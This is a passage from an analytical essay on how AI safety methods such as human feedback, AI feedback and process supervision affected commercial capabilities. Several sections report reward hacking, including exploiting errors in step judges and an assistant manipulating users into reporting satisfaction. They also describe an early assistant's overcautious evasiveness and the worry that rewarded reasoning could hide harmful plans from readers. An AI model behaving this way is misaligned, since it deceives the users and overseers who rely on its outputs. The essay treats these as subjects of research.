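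Still, the reproduction worked, and the team's larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The team trained them on machines with eight graphics processors, and it didn't have to hire anyone to compare summaries because OpenAI had published its comparisons. The long delay may have had more to do with how few people tried than with how hard the work was.

### Raters, users and servers

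Good data was probably harder to get than working code. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its raters for agreement with its own researchers, and that in 2023 there was no public research on how the wording of raters' instructions affects the result. Companies often pay raters per example, which rewards them for cutting corners. Anyone starting from the published papers had to learn by trial and error how to choose, instruct and pay raters.

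Meta's team had access to millions of ready-made examples of instructions and answers, but many were poor or too similar. Results improved notably when the team set them aside and used a much smaller number that its own contractors had written, 27,540 by the end. Data from different contracting firms produced markedly different models.

Touvron and colleagues then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. An annotator wrote a request, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was. As a chatbot improves, its answers become less like those its reward model learned from, and the reward model can quickly become less accurate, so the team collected new comparisons every week. They trained five successive versions of the chatbot. The third got worse at writing rhyming poems, and the team fixed this by putting the best answers from earlier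 versions back into the training data.

The conversations averaged about 800 tokens. If each comparison took five minutes and labor cost $15 an hour (both figures are guesses), the work took about 118,000 hours and cost $1.8 million. A company like Meta can easily afford that, but few university groups can.

Meta's team could read OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers, but the published results alone did not convince many of its members, who began the project preferring written examples. Reinforcement learning seemed to language researchers like "a somewhat shadowy field". The team changed its mind partly because it checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the contractors', which suggested spending more of the effort on comparing answers.

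Downloading somebody else's data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have used Anthropic's public set of comparisons to train more than 200 models. Anthropic deliberately gave the contractors who made the comparisons no definition of harm. The researchers read about 4,200 of the conversations that contractors had picked as the less harmful of two, and judged 11.8% acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful. The comparisons can still be useful for training a reward model, which learns from the difference between two answers, even if both are bad. But a developer who trains a model to imitate the chosen answers will be teaching it from bad examples.

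OpenAI also had customers, who supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT. Those prompts must have helped, but they don't seem to have been essential. Meta used no data from its own users, and its chatbot still performed about as well as some closed products in Meta's own human evaluations.

Nor was a reliable service a precondition, as ChatGPT's early outages showed.

### People who changed employers

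A company could also get know-how by hiring people who already had it. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and later co-led InstructGPT at OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 paper at OpenAI, also co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on its assistant. That paper came out about a month after the InstructGPT paper, when Anthropic was little more than a year old. Meta published Llama 2 fifteen months after Anthropic's paper.

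Those dates suggest that experienced people save a company a lot of time, but they are weak evidence because the people who left for Anthropic also believed in the method and wanted to use it. Meta may simply have started later. It also had help from its rivals, since it used comparisons released by Anthropic and OpenAI to start training its first reward models.

### Copying the product

Within months of ChatGPT's release, several groups found a much cheaper way to build a similar chatbot. They trained free models to imitate ChatGPT's side of conversations that users had posted online. *IterAlign* (2024) reports that one of these models, Vicuna, was trained on about 70,000 conversations without reinforcement learning. Vicuna's makers claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

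*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. The team got its general training data free from the web and could train the models on one server with eight graphics processors. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

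On tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, however, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and more imitation data didn't help. They copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and crowdworkers often missed the errors. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Imitating a single skill also worked well. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about Wikipedia-style facts, the imitations came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

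Gudibande and colleagues call imitation a false promise, which is fair if the aim is to match ChatGPT. But human-feedback training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, and that ease of use was most of what the imitation models copied. They couldn't copy the knowledge ChatGPT had from pretraining. So once ChatGPT existed, the part of it that came from safety research may have been the easiest part for a competitor to copy.

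The imitations don't show that the idea alone was enough, because the imitators drew on ChatGPT's answers, which reflected the work of OpenAI's contractors. In 2021 there was nothing comparable to imitate.

The copies were probably also worse at handling harmful requests. When Meta had people test several chatbots with about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, Vicuna was among the chatbots that broke the rules most often, and it did worse than ChatGPT. Meta wrote the rules and warns that they probably favour its own model, but that bias doesn't explain the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Vicuna was trained on conversations that people had posted online, and those may not include many refusals.

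### Recipes that anyone can follow

The missing know-how became public slowly. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) described data and recipes as the most important part of post-training and the least transparent. None of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had released its post-training data.

The Tülu 3 team, most of it at the Allen Institute for AI, released its data, code and training details. The team started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models as Meta's official chat versions, so comparing its models with Meta's comes close to isolating the effect of post-training. The win rate in the table is how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

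| Pretrained model | Average test score: open recipe | Average test score: Meta | Chat win rate: open recipe | Chat win rate: Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.1 | 62.9 | 34.5% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76.2 | 74.1 | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 80.7 | 79.0 | 51.4% | 38.5% |

The largest model's averages come from a slightly different set of tests. Lambert and colleagues had an advantage over Meta because they chose the tests and worked later. OpenAI's GPT-4o was still ahead of their largest model, with an average of 81.6 and a win rate of 65%, though it was also built on a different pretrained model. Even so, two years after ChatGPT, Meta's private know-how was no longer worth much by these measures.

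*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe from Amazon that uses no new human judgments. It relies on public data, some of it written by other companies' models, and on a reward model that anyone can download. The resulting model beat the official chat version of the same pretrained model on every reported test except creative writing, though the official version was about a year older. The human-feedback stage, now the last of eight, raised the creative-writing win rate from 39% to 53%, but the official version had 60%.

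The recipe includes the kind of warnings that research papers often omit. When the team used the prompts from Anthropic's public data unfiltered, the model got noticeably worse at programming and following instructions. Chang and colleagues also describe a fault much like the one with the end marker. If software converts a conversation to text and back to tokens at every turn, the tokens can change slightly, and the model then trains on tokens it didn't generate.

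Following a recipe still costs money. Amazon's supervised fine-tuning alone ran for about 13 days on 512 graphics processors, or roughly 160,000 processor-hours. The recipes also remain incomplete in one respect. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which comes with the training data and code for six models, says that open releases disclose their methods for building data least often. That is slowly changing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes the preference pairs used in training, and AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) includes the data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage.

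### What a reader could and couldn't predict

OpenAI's 2020 paper, published for anyone to read, showed that human feedback improves a language model's summaries. How much it would improve another company's product depended on that company's contractors, code and pretrained model. A first attempt could easily have led the company to misjudge the gain. A team with a bug in how its code marked the end of a text would have concluded that the method was nearly worthless, and a team that trusted crowdworkers' ratings of its ChatGPT imitation would have thought it had almost caught up with OpenAI.

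The people best able to forecast how large the gain would be were therefore those who had already made the method work, and most of them worked at two or three companies. Outsiders would have found these forecasts hard to check, and ChatGPT's launch showed that even the insiders could badly misjudge demand.

When rival companies do safety research together, the effect on capabilities depends on how they work together as well as on what they study. A paper mostly describes the version that worked. An engineer from another company can also explain which runs failed, what the failures looked like and which contractors to avoid. If Anthropic's early start is any guide, that knowledge could save a newcomer a year or more. Most of the benefit would go to the companies furthest behind, so a joint project could do little to improve the best product on the market and still help its competitors catch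 up.

The effect also fades as more of the know-how becomes public. Companies that pooled their experience of human-feedback training today would give each other less than they would have in 2021. With a new technique, only a few people have the know-how. A project whose members exchange only finished datasets would pass on much less of it than one in which their engineers debug each other's training runs. Competition lawyers also have reason to ask about this difference.

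## Did AI feedback and step-by-step supervision follow the same path?

Safety researchers also worked on two variations of human-feedback training that seemed commercially promising early on. In AI-feedback training (RLAIF), an AI model guided by written principles makes some or all of the comparisons that people used to make. In process supervision, developers reward each step of a model's reasoning rather than only the final answer (outcome supervision). AI feedback became a normal part of building chatbots. Process supervision looked at least as promising in 2023, but the best-documented attempt to use it in large-scale training had disappointing results.

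### Grading by written principles

Raters had rewarded Anthropic's April 2022 assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests. As a result, it often refused to discuss anything controversial, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Correcting this with human feedback would have required a large new set of judgments. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human judgments about harm with a short list of principles, called a constitution.

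Their method has two stages. The first started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would answer almost anything. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer under one of 16 principles, and it pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked for a rewrite, the new answer advised against the idea. They went through criticism and rewriting four times for each of about 183,000 requests, more than three-quarters of them written by a model, and chose a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

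The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models' revisions were almost as harmless without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the process easier to inspect.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. Another model receives both answers and a principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label, so an uncertain judgment counts for less than a confident one. The team trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still decided what counted as helpful. The remaining steps are the same as in human-feedback training.

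Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than versions trained on human feedback about harm, at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older models had learned from judgments made before that instruction existed. When trained for too long, the new model added stock reassurances to its replies, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

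### AI judgments compared with human ones

These results couldn't show whether an AI model's judgments were as good as people's, because the instructions had changed. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this directly at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large model judge pairs of answers that people had already judged, then trained a small model on each set of judgments.

AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. Lee and colleagues therefore asked the judge to compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the judge gives a summary an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70%.

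| Judged by people | Supervised fine-tuning only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and people who compared the two methods directly had no clear preference. AI feedback may have led in the last row mainly because the human data was poor. The human judgments came from the public Anthropic data, in which Chehbouni and colleagues found many harmful conversations marked as the less harmful choice.

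Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also found that the judge didn't have to be stronger than the model in training. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time.

They then tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each one. If it gives a 20% chance to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. This worked slightly better for summaries, at 74%. For helpful replies the figure was 66%, with the same model that training started from as the judge. A company could therefore improve a model using that model's own judgments, without a better one.

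### Was the value obvious from the start?

The direction AI feedback took was predictable. Researchers had worried about the cost of human judgments since before 2017, so anything that replaced those judgments would help every company that relied on them. Bai and colleagues also gave faster development as one reason for their work, since they would no longer need new human labels about harm each time they changed the model's goals.

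The uncertain part was whether AI judgments would be good enough, which depended on model size. Bai and colleagues wrote 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models did better on them, especially when they reasoned before answering. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgments. A reader could make that forecast from the published results in December 2022, but there was no comparable evidence in 2019, when GPT-2 was still copying the sentences it was supposed to summarise.

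A forecast based only on wages would have underestimated the benefit. Labels at a tenth of the price would have saved Meta only about $1.6 million of the $1.8 million estimated earlier for its comparisons. The time saved would probably have been worth more, since Meta's team needed new comparisons every week.

AI judges have also made new kinds of training practical. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers moved from having AI judges compare answers to having them assign rewards based on a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain. For a question about a late tax return, the rubric might include the correct deadline and the size of the penalty. An AI grader checks the answer against the list, so developers can use reinforcement learning on tasks where no simple program can check whether an answer is right. A rubric resembles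 a constitution written for one question, but the experiments of 2022 gave little indication of how useful this kind of training would be.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used AI judges to train its commercial model R1. To train a reward model for helpfulness, the company had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

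According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, AI feedback has many of the same problems as human feedback. DeepSeek ran into one of them when it trained a model against the helpfulness scores, which kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

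### The case for supervising the process

The machine-learning lab Ought (2022) made the case for process supervision in April 2022. One example is an AI system that advises a business. Outcome supervision trains the system on which trades, product launches and hires later made money. Process supervision trains it on which decisions look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them.

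Ought expected process supervision to have two benefits. In the short term, it would help with tasks that have no outcomes to learn from, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, it would be safer, because a powerful system trained on outcomes might find ways to game the measure of success, with catastrophic results. So Ought explicitly predicted a capability advance and saw it as an advantage of the technique. It was also building Elicit, a research assistant that helps people review scientific literature, on the same principle.

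*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the safety argument with an assistant that is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could earn more reward by influencing users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, an action earns no extra reward for changing their preferences later, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to change them.

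### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind also ran what they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used school word problems and counted both wrong final answers and right answers reached through at least one wrong step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but wrote along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

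For outcome supervision, the team had the model attempt each problem many times and trained it on the attempts that ended in the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. In some versions, they then used a reward model to help pick the best of 96 attempts at each test problem.

| Training | Reward model used to pick an answer | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
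| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Trained on human judgments of steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision improved the reasoning but made little difference to the final answers. It also needed far more labelling, with hundreds of tokens per question compared with one to four for outcome supervision. The last column is imprecise because raters checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

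The predictions of the reward model trained only on final answers matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can lead to a high reward, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction.

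They concluded that outcome supervision tends to suit tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process supervision suits the rest. A forecaster who adopted this rule in November 2022 would have made good predictions.

Six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more encouraging result on MATH, a set of harder contest problems. They collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, about 80 times as many as the DeepMind team, and trained a reward model on them to choose among many candidate solutions. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a representative sample of the test problems, significantly more than with a reward model trained on final answers. They also found that human judgments were more useful when the team selected which solutions people judged. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman's team with first showing that checking steps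 independently improves mathematical reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, and they hoped this would encourage others to adopt it. In mid-2023, it would have been reasonable to predict wide adoption, because the technique seemed to improve performance and the company that tested it had just succeeded with human feedback.

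### DeepSeek rewards the final answer

In January 2025, DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero that had learned to reason with almost no supervision of its steps. It was rewarded for correct results, which a program checked by comparing its final answer to a math problem with the known one or by running its code against tests. A second reward covered only format, such as whether the reasoning appeared between the right markers.

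For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Each attempt also gets a single score, so a bad step in a successful attempt gets credit along with the good ones, which is the problem process supervision was meant to correct.

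The simple reward still raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a contest for high-school students. The model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek had skipped supervised fine-tuning at the start because it thought human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. Ought had wanted AI systems to reason in steps that people understand, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

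*DeepSeek-R1* lists step-by-step supervision among its failed attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because people are too slow and automatic labels may not be good enough. And a model trained against a learned judge of steps learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, while retraining the judge takes more computing. DeepSeek found such judges good at ranking finished answers, but thought their benefits in large-scale training were limited compared with the extra computing they required. It gave no figures for these experiments and added that its failures didn't prove the method couldn't work.

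The scale of the training helps explain the problem with human labels. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A program can check that many final answers with little computation, but people would have had to read every line of reasoning in solutions that could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek's result is compatible with OpenAI's 2023 result, since Lightman and colleagues used their step-grading model to choose among solutions, and DeepSeek also found such a model useful for that. But an alignment tax is always relative to some alternative. In 2023 the alternative was a learned reward model, which made errors. By 2025 it was reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, and the tax on process supervision went from negative to positive even though the technique had not got worse.

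A forecaster who had seen only DeepSeek's early, small experiments would have underestimated process supervision's main competitor. Those experiments applied the same training to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve. The gains came with models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size wasn't the only thing that mattered, since the company later got good results from a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics. Small models had given a similarly misleading picture of human feedback's effect on test scores.

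### Where rewards for steps may still help

Researchers have kept working on process supervision, partly by removing the human labour. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a program has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often the final answer is right. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the latest step gets a score of 0.75.

This costs little, but the resulting score measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether a person would understand or approve of it. That makes the method closer to outcome supervision applied to each step. Developers who use it still get more precise feedback, but most of Ought's safety argument no longer applies.

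More precise feedback still has value. According to *VeriGate* (2026), rewarding each step helps a model learn which parts of an attempt were good or bad and makes learning more efficient, but a model trained directly on these rewards can exploit errors by the judge that scores the steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports evidence that such judges typically fail on problems harder than those in the two datasets used in 2022 and 2023, and do worse there than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step.

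Some of the newer work covers tasks whose final results are hard to check. *BioPRM* (2026) presents a judge for the steps of biological laboratory protocols and mentions similar projects in science and medicine. *PRO-Step* deals with systems that answer questions from documents they look up, where each step has to be logical and supported by the documents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step with a program, since a learned judge can be gamed. It also notes that when an AI system acts over many steps, it's often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. These are research projects, and they provide little evidence of how much companies use rewards for steps in their products.

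Ought's forecast was about tasks of this kind, so success with checkable mathematics doesn't refute it. But rubrics are now an alternative to process supervision for these tasks as well. Using a rubric, an AI grader can mark a business plan before anyone knows whether the plan will make money, which is close to what Ought wanted from its business adviser. The grader may look only at the finished plan, though, and not at how the model arrived at it.

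### Leaving the written reasoning alone

The safety argument has also changed. Some developers now avoid rewarding a model's written reasoning so that people can still learn from it. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to produce it regardless of how it reaches its answers, which would make harmful plans harder to detect by reading the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that a model's written steps don't necessarily represent what happens inside the network.

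DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the whole output, including the reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered programming scores and left mathematics scores about the same. DeepSeek accepted this small, positive alignment tax because people find the output easier to read.

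A forecaster in 2022 would have struggled to predict this change. Ought had recommended supervising the reasoning to make AI safer, but within a few years some developers saw a safety reason not to reward the reasoning. A company that had agreed with its rivals in 2022 to develop process supervision as a safety method might later have found that both its safety value and its commercial value were in dispute.

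### Direction, size and date

| | Human-feedback training | AI-feedback training | Process supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Well supported for language by September 2020 | Clear in the first paper, and right | Looked positive in 2023; right for choosing among answers, wrong for DeepSeek's large-scale training |
| Size | Much larger than most of ChatGPT's makers expected | Similar quality for less than a tenth of the labelling cost; no good estimate for rubrics | Significant in OpenAI's test, limited in DeepSeek's |
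| Date | Four and a half years from the 2017 paper to OpenAI's default models | Worked on a general assistant in the first paper; matched human feedback in a direct test nine months later | No date given, and still uncertain for the tasks Ought had in mind |

AI feedback was the easiest of the three to predict because it made something companies already did cheaper. By the end of 2022 they were paying for human comparisons, and the main open question was whether a model could make those comparisons well enough. Researchers could begin to test that with a few hundred questions. Human feedback had been harder to predict because in 2017 there was no comparable product for it to improve.

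Process supervision with human labels made training more expensive, so it had to produce better results to justify the expense. Whether it could depended on what the alternatives would later cost, which the experiments of 2022 and 2023 couldn't measure. Uesato and colleagues still came close to predicting the outcome, because they described when each method would be the better choice instead of picking a single winner. They identified the kind of task on which process supervision would be hardest to justify, but didn't predict how soon reinforcement learning on checkable answers would become so effective.

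## Could a test applied in advance have picked out the right techniques?

Uesato and colleagues' rule for process supervision covers only one choice between two techniques. A company looking at a dozen proposals needs a test that works for any of them before the results are in, and for a long time there was none. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* is an undated project proposal whose author complained that nobody seemed to have studied the question thoroughly. The author also suspected that safety researchers were relaxed about advancing capabilities partly because they wanted to carry on with their own work. The proposal called for one to four people to spend up to two years on the problem and write guidelines.

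### Safety gains compared with capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the best-developed test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Suppose a lab tries two ways of improving the same model. The first raises its score on a safety measure and leaves its other scores unchanged, while the second raises all of them. The second produces a better product, but a more capable model can also do more damage, so the first is the clearer gain in safety.

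They suggest that the researcher first measure how much the method advances the safety goal, and then how much it changes a stand-in for general capability, such as scores on Atari games or on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

A researcher can fill in a questionnaire before having any results. Six of its questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and no single answer is decisive. One is whether the work makes progress on tasks that capability researchers already study. Another is whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including planning, efficiency, and "executing clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness". The researcher also has to name a way the work could speed up capabilities.

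InstructGPT fits that list of goals almost word for word, and Hendrycks and Mazeika saw the connection. They cited Anthropic's assistant as an example of training on users' preferences about everyday tasks, and warned that this can amount to making a model more intelligent, since users prefer smarter models. They were right about the technique and its effect on capabilities, but OpenAI had published its InstructGPT results three months earlier, so this was much easier to see than it would have been in 2017.

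The questionnaire would probably have flagged the 2017 paper too, because Atari games were a standard subject of capability research and sequential decision making is on the list of goals. But the same reasons applied to nearly all reinforcement learning work that year, including much that never led to a capability advance.

The measurements would have done worse than the questions. Human feedback had brought no general gain in Atari scores, and it lowered some of InstructGPT's test scores. Following the two steps with standard benchmarks would have shown better behaviour with a small loss in capability, which is close to the ideal result under this test. The gains were in ease of use and commercial value, which those benchmarks didn't measure.

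Ratios cause a problem of their own. A project that yields one unit of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio, so it beats a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability. In an online exchange soon after ChatGPT's release, a researcher who had worked on human feedback early on proposed scoring projects by something like

$$\text{value} = S - X \cdot C$$

where $S$ is the progress in safety, $C$ is the amount by which the work speeds up AI, and $X$ says how bad a unit of speeding up is. The larger project is then better whenever $10 - X > 1$, that is, whenever $X$ is below 9. A defender of the test agreed that the balance is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers under competitive pressure would talk themselves into favourable estimates. As a working rule, he preferred that they aim for almost no capability effect at all.

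### Ranking models by safety and by capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, wanted to replace this kind of argument with numbers. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on the same scale, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

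$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80%.

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By this standard, about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments on both sides for most areas, and conclude that nobody should trust verbal arguments about which safety work is distinct from capability work.

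Some verbal arguments had done rather well, though. Two years earlier, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) had said how far work in each main area of safety research would advance general capabilities.

| Area | Verdict in 2022: would work on it advance capabilities? | Correlation in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' preferences about answers | Yes, because people prefer smarter models | 79% (MT-Bench, a test of conversation) |
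| Truthfulness | Yes, where it means accuracy | 81% (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) |
| Trick questions written by people | Apparently yes | 82% (ANLI, on drawing inferences from text) |
| Automated attacks on a model | Not much | −28% for text, −42% for images |
| Calibration, or knowing how sure to be | No, but avoid the Brier score | 20% for calibration error, 96% for the Brier score |
| Ethics | Avoidable | 82% (ETHICS, on moral knowledge), −50% (MACHIAVELLI, on behaviour in games) |

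The two rows about attacks are the most impressive. One can argue that resistance to attack is a narrow skill that doesn't make a model more capable in general, or that it is just good generalisation. Both arguments apply equally well to trick questions and to automated attacks, yet the correlations have opposite signs, and Woodside and Hendrycks had put the two in different groups. They had help from results that were already public, and Hendrycks contributed to both columns of the table, so this is weak evidence that an outsider could have made the same prediction.

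The Brier score shows how much depends on the choice of measure. In the simple case where a model always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the score is

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so has perfect calibration, and scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but claims 99% is overconfident, and scores about 0.05. A researcher who used the Brier score to compare models would conclude that the second is better calibrated, because the term for accuracy swamps the term for calibration.

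The two columns in the ethics row answer different questions, so their disagreement need not mean that either side was wrong. Woodside and Hendrycks asked separately whether more capable models would do better in an area and whether work on the area would make models more capable. For ethics, they answered yes to the first question and mostly no to the second. Ren and colleagues' correlation is mainly evidence about the first. It compares different models, so it shows that larger models recognise moral considerations more easily. It can't show whether teaching a model ethics also makes it better at mathematics, which would require comparing the same model trained with and without the technique.

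Someone forecasting capability effects needs the answer to that other question. High correlations are still a useful warning, because a team told to raise a score can often do so just by making the model more capable. But the method also needs established benchmarks and a few dozen models to run them on, so it can't be used to test a new idea. In 2017 there were no chat models to rank. Even in 2024, Ren and colleagues left out research on understanding models' inner workings because it had no established benchmarks.

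### Obstacles to sale, and who should hear about a finding

Habryka's question, whether a technique removes a commercial bottleneck, is simpler than either of these tests. It needs no models or measurements, and it targets commercial value, which the benchmarks missed.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire also includes a question about the opposite worry, that an approach might trade off strongly against economic usefulness, because companies are unlikely to adopt such an approach without regulation. Their ideal technique therefore reduces usefulness little enough for companies to accept it but doesn't improve capabilities, which leaves a fairly narrow range of techniques.

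The sales question is weak because a determined person can answer yes to it for almost anything. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post written partly to interest capability researchers in alignment, points out that alignment work can enable product launches. It lists 14 topics that serve both purposes, including human feedback, process supervision, debate between AI systems and the study of models' inner workings. The list is reasonable as a set of opportunities, but it wouldn't help a forecaster pick the one or two that would change the industry, except by noting that human feedback is the most prominent example so far.

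*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI, mainly because companies will pay for the work that makes AI more useful anyway. It also suggests considering whether to share some dual-use findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes.

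Selective sharing depends on one of the other tests, because someone has to recognise the dual-use finding in time. It would also have suited human feedback poorly. In 2017 the groups working to reduce AI risks included teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later took the method to a new company. Limiting the findings to such groups would have kept them from universities and Meta, but not from the companies that first turned the method into products.

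### Can alignment work be separated from capability work?

All of these tests assume that some safety work advances capabilities much less than other safety work does. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that this distinction is mostly false for practical alignment work. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post offensive messages in 2016, he wrote, AI would still be a minor news story. He compared alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. In his view, alignment speeds up AI by making it more attractive to customers and investors and more acceptable to governments.

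He described a dilemma in which safe systems may be impossible without practical alignment work, but that work also hastens the systems people worry about. He did not conclude that people should stop doing it.

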